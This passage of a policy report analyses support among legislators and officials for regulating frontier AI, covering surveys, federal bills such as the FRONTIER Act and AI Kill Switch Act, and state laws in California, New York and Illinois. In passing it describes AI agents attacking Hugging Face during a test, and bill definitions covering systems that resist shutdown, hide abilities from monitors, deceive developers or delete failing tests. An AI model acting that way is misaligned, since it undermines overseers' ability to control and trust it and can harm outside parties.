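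A smaller poll from Ohio suggests that the parties there disagree about who should regulate AI. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports on an anonymous March 2026 survey answered by 40 of the state's 132 legislators. Among Democrats, 73 percent wanted federal regulation, 7 percent wanted state regulation and 20 percent were undecided. Among Republicans, 40 percent wanted state regulation, 28 percent wanted federal regulation, 24 percent were undecided and only 8 percent thought nobody should regulate AI. The percentages match a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which 8 percent of Republicans would be two people.

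The poll improves on CNCT's by letting respondents reject regulation altogether, and almost none did. But many Ohio Republicans wanted their own state to regulate, so their answers are weak evidence of support for a federal law.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Only one of these surveys asked the same questions twice, once before ChatGPT came out and once after. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials for researchers, drew a random sample of them in each year and collected 524 complete responses in 2022 and 504 in 2023.

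Agreement that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56 to 74 percent. The rise was largest among Republicans, from 43 to 68 percent; among Democrats, agreement rose from 75 to 84 percent. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effects up to 2100. In 2022 they were evenly divided, but in 2023, 55 percent expected bad effects and 22 percent expected good ones.

An 18-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance in samples this large, although Hatz and colleagues caution that other events in those months may have contributed. The rise can be read as evidence of broad support or as a reaction to what happened just before it.

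These officials have little say over frontier AI. Fifty-seven percent thought their own government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and about half felt too poorly informed to make any. When they agreed that "the government" should regulate AI, they were usually supporting regulation by someone else.

### British MPs, and the limits of American evidence

The polling company YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs, chosen to represent the make-up of the House of Commons, online between 3 and 31 May 2023 for a group called Appraise. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44 percent of MPs felt optimistic about AI, but only 23 percent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The survey also covered whether existing regulators were competent to govern AI, which was the central question in AI policy at the time because the government had just left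 regulation to them.

The headline figures don't measure support for regulation, because an MP can be optimistic about AI and still want binding rules on the companies that build it. The figures are also out of date, since the general election of July 2024 replaced about half of the Commons and brought in a Labour majority that had campaigned on regulating frontier AI developers.

The views of members of the European Parliament, or of legislators in Canada and Australia, can't be inferred from American results. Congressional staff answered in a country where the president opposes most AI rules and a federal law might override state ones. The EU already has an AI law, so for a member of the European Parliament, "do you support AI regulation?" could mean keeping that law, delaying it or making it stricter.

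### Who answers, and who asks

Few congressional staff answer surveys. The Congressional Management Foundation invited more than 2,700 senior staff to take one in 2023, and 138, or about 5 percent, took part (*State of the Congress 2024*, 2024). An academic survey described by LegBranch in 2017 received 441 responses from 8,485 people, also about 5 percent. Many congressional offices have policies against taking surveys (LegBranch, *Congressional Staff*). The 2 percent response rate in the state legislators' survey is therefore low but not alarming.

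A low response rate matters most when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Legislators who open an email about AI policy are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, but they may worry about it more or like it more, so the direction of the error is hard to guess. Canvass respondents sign themselves up, and Punchbowl News' *Democratic Hill aides* includes an invitation for readers to do so. CNCT's poll probably reaches mainly people who use its app. A random sample of 85 would have a margin of error of about 11 points for a result near 50 percent, and the true error could be larger with volunteers.

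Staff can also be wrong about what other people think. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes 2018) surveyed senior congressional staff and found that they systematically misjudged their constituents' opinions. Staff presumably know their own boss better than they know a whole district. But the 63 percent who said that AI legislation was important to their member were still speaking for someone else, and a staffer may hesitate to say that the boss doesn't care about a known danger.

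The organisations that publish these surveys have interests too. HillFaith wants attention from aides, and its press release says aides are "increasingly wary" of taking power from the states, although a single poll can't show an increase. LSG advises clients on public affairs, but its AI question was one item in a long list of bills, and the wording doesn't obviously favour anyone. Two of the four researchers behind the local survey work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, and a third is affiliated with it. The four filed their analysis plan before analysing the results and published their questions, so readers can check for slanted wording. These steps don't correct for people's tendency to agree with statements pollsters put to them, which may have raised both the 56 and the 74 percent.

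### How little these surveys ask about severe risk

The largest survey of federal officials in this group, by the consultancy Penta Group, questioned 2,060 policymakers and senior staff. The results reported in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) cover how these officials use AI themselves, not their views on regulation. Six in ten used it every day, and 27 percent said it informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. The questions in the other surveys are more closely related to severe risk, but none is about it.

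| Survey | Who answered | Reported question closest to severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| HillFaith, undated | Congressional aides | Should government or private industry come first in regulating AI? |
| Punchbowl News, 2023 | Senior congressional staff | Does your member think it important to prioritise a law on AI's potential risks? |
| Jacobson and colleagues, 2021–22 | State legislators | Are AI's social and ethical risks a major concern? |
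| Axios, 2026 | Ohio legislators | Who should regulate AI? |
| Hatz and colleagues, 2022 and 2023 | Local officials | Would it help to have rules that keep AI systems safe, robust and fair? |
| Appraise, 2023 | British MPs | How do you feel about AI's effects on jobs and fairness, and its speed of development? |

The Canvass question about "potential risks" comes closest to asking about the risks of advanced AI, but an aide could have answered it with deepfakes, job losses or children's safety in mind. In April 2026 LSG listed online protections for children separately from the AI framework, so respondents were less likely to confuse the two. CNCT's questions, as HillFaith reports them, don't make that separation.

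The local officials' survey asked about 15 policies, including data privacy, retraining for workers, a robot tax and universal basic income. 72 percent of respondents supported "safe, robust, and fair" regulation of deployed systems. Someone worried only about biased hiring software could agree with that, and "deployed" leaves out systems still in testing, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face. The survey did cover one catastrophe, war between great powers, which 56 percent expected AI to make more likely, but safety audits of frontier developers would do little about that risk.

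None of these results measures support for compulsory audits of frontier models, shutdown powers, licences or a ban on superintelligence. The statement that ControlAI's British supporters signed is better evidence of support for rules on severe risk than any of the surveys, though the signatories were volunteers and signed in public. The surveys were conducted too early to show whether the incidents of 2026 changed officials' minds. The most recent one with known dates, the April Canvass, closed in the month Anthropic restricted Mythos and almost three months before the attack on Hugging Face.

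## Whether support in Washington can become federal law

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring frontier AI developers to guard against severe harms, although members had introduced several bills that would. The bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. They still show which duties Republicans and Democrats have been willing to propose together.

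### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the most comprehensive of these bills. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the congressional history in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) and the sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring date the introduction to June, but may have been thinking of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the 269-page discussion draft that the bill grew out of, which the two representatives published on 4 June.

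The bill applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. Bigger companies have more duties, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers:

| Tier | Size, measured over the previous 36 months | Duties added |
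|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass a yearly audit; register with the government; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside verifier for continuous assessment |

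The June draft set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Under the July version, a laboratory that spends billions on research but has sold little so far could also count as large.

The yearly audit checks whether a company complies with its duties. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the company's precautions are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its next model to cure diseases could argue that this justifies a considerable risk, so the strictness of the standard would depend on the verifier's estimate of the benefits.

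The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI that helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A verifier who finds that such a risk is imminent has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one. The Secretary needs a new finding to renew the order, and has to justify the order if the company asks for a hearing. Defying the order could cost the company $10 million per violation per day.

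Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill, and by 18 November it had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring. Some sponsors were lukewarm. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill "not perfect" but the kind that "can actually pass this Congress". The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on the same subjects, and most of the disagreement among Democrats has been over that clause.

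### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill on the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, but only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop the system from running and shut it down altogether. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who could then order a shutdown or a milder measure.

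The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario"

The Secretary can act only after an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary act on a risk. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a system hiding something from its monitors counts as a covered incident even if nobody has been hurt. The definition of loss of control is also very broad, including any case outside structured testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that would include a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program.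 The Secretary's orders must be proportionate, and a company can petition against one within 48 hours, but it must obey the order in the meantime.

The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face because, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the testing exemption does not apply, since the bill defines red-teaming, the main kind of testing it exempts, as taking place in a controlled environment, and agents attacking another company have left that environment. The model's unreleased status is harder to argue around because the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The FRONTIER Act does not have this gap, since its reporting duties and emergency orders also cover models in internal use.

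Broadband Breakfast also calls the attack "the breach behind the bill". But the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from early June. Both bills are therefore some evidence against the event-driven view. The attack did help their sponsors argue for them. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited it in the announcement of the FRONTIER Act as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

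### Bills that would delay or stop a model

Some proposals would make companies wait before they release a model. On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, access to each covered model before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Companies could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This is close to a licence, except that a company could release its model if the agency missed the deadline.

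Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed something similar more than a year earlier. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would make developers put advanced models through a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deploying them. With Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, Hawley has also proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking.

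The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by contrast, would keep a model off the market if the government did nothing. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House a day later, according to The Standard. Besides its permanent ban, the bill would pause work on every AI system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. An administration could therefore prolong the pause by hiring slowly. ExecutiveGov reports that companies that broke the rules could face what the bill calls a "corporate death penalty".

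Other Democrats want strict duties for developers without a ban. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that would have government and independent experts test dangerous models continuously. Before a release, auditors would have to confirm that developers had met federal safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Cantwell chaired the committee from 2021 to 2025 and could chair it again now that Democrats have won the Senate. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Warner's separate framework, published in July, proposes testing run by the National Institute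 of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and a prohibition on software meant to bypass AI safety controls.

### The Senate talks that produced no bill

The most senior Republicans involved in any of these efforts are Senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. In September they were working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, to revise a bill she and Thune first introduced in 2023. People familiar with the talks said that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had largely motivated them and that a bill could appear within a week, according to IAPP.

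The three were considering a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove they were taking such steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A duty of care does not tell a company which tests to run, so it adapts easily as the technology changes, but the company may not learn what was "reasonable" until after something has gone wrong. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. The talks had stalled by the end of September.

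In November, Cruz said he still hoped to see the parties "finding common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

### Which proposals have Republican sponsors

| Proposal | Main duty | Republicans behind it | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Published frameworks, outside verification, emergency suspensions | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
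| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut systems down; shutdown orders | Moran | In committee |
| American AI Security Act | Government review before release | Lawler | In committee |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Federal testing before deployment | Hawley | Introduced in 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liability for hacking by AI agents | Hawley | Proposed |
| Senate talks | Duty of care | Thune, Cruz | No agreed bill when talks stalled |
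| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause, then a permanent ban | None among its named sponsors | In committee in both chambers |

Warner's bill also has only Democratic sponsors. Some Republicans do support strict rules: Lawler and Hawley have both backed compulsory testing before release, which could delay a product that a company is ready to sell. But unlike the Warner and Sanders bills, every bill with a Republican sponsor lets companies keep developing more capable models unless officials find a specific danger. Several also concentrate on weapons and hacking, which members can treat as national security. Republicans who support these bills have accepted that the government may interfere with a particular model, but this doesn't commit them to a general pause.

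One sponsor is not much evidence about a party, however.

### Why none of these bills has had a vote

House members have found it easier to agree on bills than to get them to the floor. Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into 11 bills so that committees could consider the parts separately. The bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee, Energy and Commerce. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow," hoped for a hearing there in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December.

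Strictness can't explain all of the delay. Obernolte also has a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, which Lieu co-sponsors. It went to committee in May 2025, and by late November 2026 the committee had not held a markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on whether to advance it. Protecting whistleblowers would burden developers far less than a shutdown order. An 18-month delay for a mild bill with support from both parties fits the weak-commitment view better than the growth-first view.

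In September, 107 House Democrats signed a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Such a letter is easy to sign just before an election because it makes demands of the other party's leader. A second letter, asking the leadership to speed up pending bills, came from a bipartisan group of only ten House members, but the Republicans among them were pressing their own leaders.

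The Senate can act when a bill has broad appeal. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill that would change federal permitting and direct regulators to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Frontier AI companies need data centres, but the bill would not give these companies any safety duties for their models.

Congress passes a defence bill every year, and members often attach unrelated measures to it. The AI provisions that Lau and colleagues describe as under negotiation for the bill on 1 December concerned chip exports to China.

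### Trahan's rewrite and the split among Democrats

House Democrats disagree about pre-emption and about who should write the law. The June draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. When it appeared, Lieu and the other co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The FRONTIER Act narrowed the pre-emption clause to transparency, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk, but dropped the three-year limit.

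Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, she published an outline of a new version that would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not backed the changes by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues. Lieu is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. He would accept a federal law only if it lets states go further.

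With a House majority, Trahan no longer needs Republican votes to pass a bill there. She still needs them in the Senate, and Obernolte offered his party a single national standard, among other things, in exchange for new duties on companies. A stricter bill could therefore pass the House more easily but be less likely to become law.

Senate Democrats are also divided over procedure. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a select committee to bring the work together, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supports the idea. But Van Hollen lost the party's leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not said whether he supports the committee. Cruz said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense".

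### The new House caucus

On 19 November Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Like other congressional caucuses, it is an informal group that cannot vote a bill out of committee. It plans to propose AI safety bills, endorse existing bipartisan ones and arrange briefings by developers and experts after serious incidents, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), from Whitesides' office. Its launch statement names loss of control and catastrophic misuse among the dangers, so members who joined have endorsed more than a general wish to regulate AI.

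Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, finds it notable that seven of the caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Including the three co-chairs, the caucus has 29 members, eight of them Republicans. Three of those eight represent Utah, where the White House helped defeat a frontier AI bill in February.

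The caucus's members range from Obernolte to Casar, the House sponsor of the superintelligence ban. It is therefore a good place to find out what both would vote for, but we can infer little from membership about which measure a member supports. The founders promise "targeted" rules that protect innovation, and Whitesides rejects the choice between "doing nothing and banning AI altogether", even though Casar and other supporters of the ban belong to his caucus.

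### What the White House has offered

The Trump administration has asked for legislation, but mostly on subjects other than the risks of advanced AI. In its March 2026 framework, besides seeking pre-emption of state laws, it called on Congress to protect children, prevent surges in electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to the Associated Press.

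The administration has chosen voluntary arrangements for frontier models. The executive order of 2 June ruled out compulsory licensing and directed agencies to design a process through which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. In August the White House outlined the process to a handful of technology companies. By September more than two dozen advocates from the left and right were asking it to publish the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain them. Until those details are public, outsiders cannot judge how thorough the reviews are.

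In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but does not rule out later regulation. The FRONTIER Act would also send outside assessors into the largest companies, but the government would license them, and a company that refused to cooperate could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. Trump has already accepted outside audits in principle, so he might find it easier to sign a law requiring them than one that creates a new government power.

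Trump's own statements are less encouraging for supporters of regulation. On 14 September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the US "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News. He has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

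Thune thinks the president is more flexible than he sounds. Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, quotes Thune as saying that Trump is "not really dug in" and that he himself believes "the threats are real". Thune knows Trump's views better than most senators do, but he was also negotiating a bill and had an interest in making it look viable. The order and the accord don't settle whether Trump is flexible, since a president could choose voluntary measures as a first step towards compulsory ones or as a way to avoid them.

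### The votes from January 2027

Lau and colleagues count 173 House Republicans against the Democrats' 259 or more, which leaves three of the 435 seats uncounted. The Democrats' 56 senators, who will face 44 Republicans, include independents such as Sanders. If every member votes and every Democrat supports a bill, the numbers work out as follows:

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic votes | At least 259 | 56 |
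| Votes needed to pass a bill | 218 | 60, to end debate |
| Republicans needed | 0 | 4 |
| Votes needed to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed | 31 at most | 11 |
| Share of that chamber's Republicans | About 18% | 25% |

If Democrats won all three uncounted House seats, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto instead of 31. In the Senate, each Democrat who votes no must be replaced by another Republican. The same is true in the House on an override vote, but on an ordinary House vote Democratic leaders can lose 41 of their own members and still win.

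Winning over four Republican senators looks possible. Hawley has sponsored binding bills, and Thune and Cruz have negotiated one, so supporters would need only one more Republican. But these three have not backed the same text, and Democrats would have to choose a bill that all of them could accept. A bill imposing a duty of care or compulsory testing is more realistic than the Sanders bill, which would probably lose some Democrats as well.

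Supporters are much further from having the votes to override a veto. At least 11 House Republicans have joined the new caucus or put their names to the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act or the American AI Security Act. Even if all of them sit in the next Congress and would vote against Trump, supporters would still be up to 20 votes short. Defying a president on a veto is also harder than joining a caucus.

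Absences could make an override slightly easier, because the Constitution requires two-thirds of the members who vote, not two-thirds of all members. A Republican who prefers not to confront Trump could therefore help by staying away. If all 56 Democrats voted in favour and ten Republican senators were absent, an override would need 60 of the remaining 90 votes, including four from Republicans. But ten absences would be conspicuous, and the White House would know they were deliberate.

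Lieu wants Congress to pass his kill switch bill in the short lame-duck session before January, while outgoing members can still vote. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November, but that gives him no control over the floor until his party takes over, so Johnson would have to schedule the vote.

Most ways of passing a federal law in 2027 therefore require Trump's signature. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the March framework, although he thought it could be difficult to do this and still convince constituents that a bill addressed all their concerns. Protections for children and electricity customers might attract Republican votes and Trump's signature, and Democrats could try to add requirements for incident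 reports or audits to the same bill. But negotiators who needed a deal could drop those requirements first, since the framework's aims, as listed by the Associated Press, do not include preventing catastrophic harm.

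## What US states have enacted and whether Washington can override them

While Congress has debated, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws imposing duties on frontier AI developers. These laws are the strongest American evidence of enacted support, because legislators voted for them and governors signed them. In Illinois and New York, they did so despite a White House campaign against state AI laws. But the state laws require less of companies than several of the federal bills would, and Congress could still override them.

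### Three laws built on one template

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as variations on the same "core regulatory template". All three require a published safety framework and incident reports, and their main duties apply above California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later (Mondaq). Most of Illinois' SB 315 takes effect then too, but its audit requirement doesn't apply until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

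| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Gavin Newsom, 29 September 2025 | Kathy Hochul, December 2025 | JB Pritzker, 6 July 2026 |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Compulsory every year |
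| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. The developer must explain how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it protects the model from theft. It must also cover the risks from models it uses internally, and usually send the state a summary of those risks every three months. But the law sets no standard for the precautions, so a developer with a weak framework could still comply.

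The company must also follow its framework, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. That maximum is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), most reportable incidents involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in almost the same terms as the FRONTIER Act. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries, so OpenAI might have had to report it only under that exception.

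California's first official summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027. Until officials publish it or take a company to court, there will be little evidence of how seriously the state enforces the law.

### What California gave up

SB 53 replaced a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both. The official analysis in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows how much he conceded:

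| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk | Company explains how it manages the risk |
| Shutdown | Company must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Audit | Compulsory | Optional |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing state offices |
| Largest penalty for a developer | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million |

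SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum penalty for a first offence would have been at least $10 million. The bill would also have required data centre operators to check whether customers intended to train a covered model.

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier AI. Its June 2025 report favoured transparency, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to carry out some of its recommendations. He then made further concessions to critics. By September, the bill no longer had the summer drafts' compulsory audits from 2030, $100 million revenue threshold or $10 million maximum penalty. It also no longer let the attorney general change which developers the law covered, and it counted fewer events as incidents when no harm resulted. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group,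 still opposed it.

California's Assembly passed the final text of SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 to 0 in May, but that vote is poor evidence of support for the final duties because the working group had not yet published its report.

The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Making the frameworks compulsory stops a company from quietly dropping its own, but requires little new from the leading companies. This largely fits the weak-commitment view, since the most burdensome duties were gone before the governor signed.

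California returned to AI audits in 2026, when Newsom signed two bills on 9 September, neither of which requires an audit. The first, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, with rules on conflicts of interest. From then on, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. The second, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria and application rules for auditors that want to be designated "independent verification organizations". No AI company has to hire one, according to the bill's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), but a company that does can cite the audit as evidence if someone sues it over harm.

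In July, SB 813 still included a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The Senate had passed an earlier version 31 to 7, and it approved the final text, which left out the commission, 37 to 0.

Industry groups had told legislators that AI auditing barely existed as a profession and had no agreed standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the absence of rules for auditors rather than a lack of interest. If so, the two new laws remove that obstacle. But if companies mainly dislike the cost or the loss of secrecy, they will probably raise another objection when legislators consider Newsom's November proposal for compulsory testing.

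### Why the audit survived in Illinois

New York's legislators also dropped compulsory audits and whistleblower protections from the final RAISE Act, but Illinois kept both. Auditors there can see any material they reasonably need, and must report whether the company substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. State officials can read the whole report, and the company has to publish a summary. The auditor does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

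The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade site. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) also describes the House vote as unanimous and the Senate vote as nearly so. Every House Republican who voted therefore supported compulsory audits of frontier developers, which is the best evidence so far that such audits can win support from both parties.

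The Illinois vote was also easier than it looks, because OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, however, argued that there were no credible auditors to do the work. In 2024 Anthropic had wanted to develop outside testing gradually, but by June 2026 its chief executive wanted the law to require it. The vote shows that legislators will impose audits when leading developers accept them. It is still unclear whether they would do so over those developers' objections, though California's record suggests they would not.

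### What the sponsors want beyond their own laws

Five of the legislators behind these laws, including Wiener, have since said that much more is needed. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September 2026, calls on all frontier developers to agree immediately on a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The companies would negotiate limits on the pace of development, and third parties would verify compliance. The legislators argue that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe until safety research catches up.

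None of the three laws slows development, so the sponsors were asking companies to do voluntarily what their laws do not require. They say the agreement would not replace government action, but they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, links the appeal to new reports on the Hugging Face attack. The incident seems to have prompted these legislators to ask for more, but they had supported binding rules long before it.

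### Few state AI laws concern severe risk

People on both sides of the debate cite the large number of state AI bills. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) counted 1,093 in the 2025 session. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) used a Vanderbilt University database that listed 1,065, of which governors had signed 219 by 11 August. The industry count mentioned earlier included more bills but only 131 laws, so the totals depend heavily on what each group counts as an AI law.

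None of those 219 laws was a comprehensive frontier AI law, because California and New York did not enact theirs until later in the year. Many AI laws address other issues. States have banned sexual deepfakes, limited AI in political advertising and restricted how health insurers use it to decide claims, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Other laws only set up a task force or provide funding. Winters and Weiland, who oppose deregulation, also cite a narrower count of 56 bills that would regulate private companies in general, six of which had passed by July.

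Their figures also show that 62 percent of the 219 laws came from states that Trump won in 2024. This is good evidence that Republican states are willing to legislate on AI, but not that they are willing to regulate its severe risks. The three states with frontier AI laws all voted against Trump and have Democratic governors.

### Two readings of the 99–1 vote

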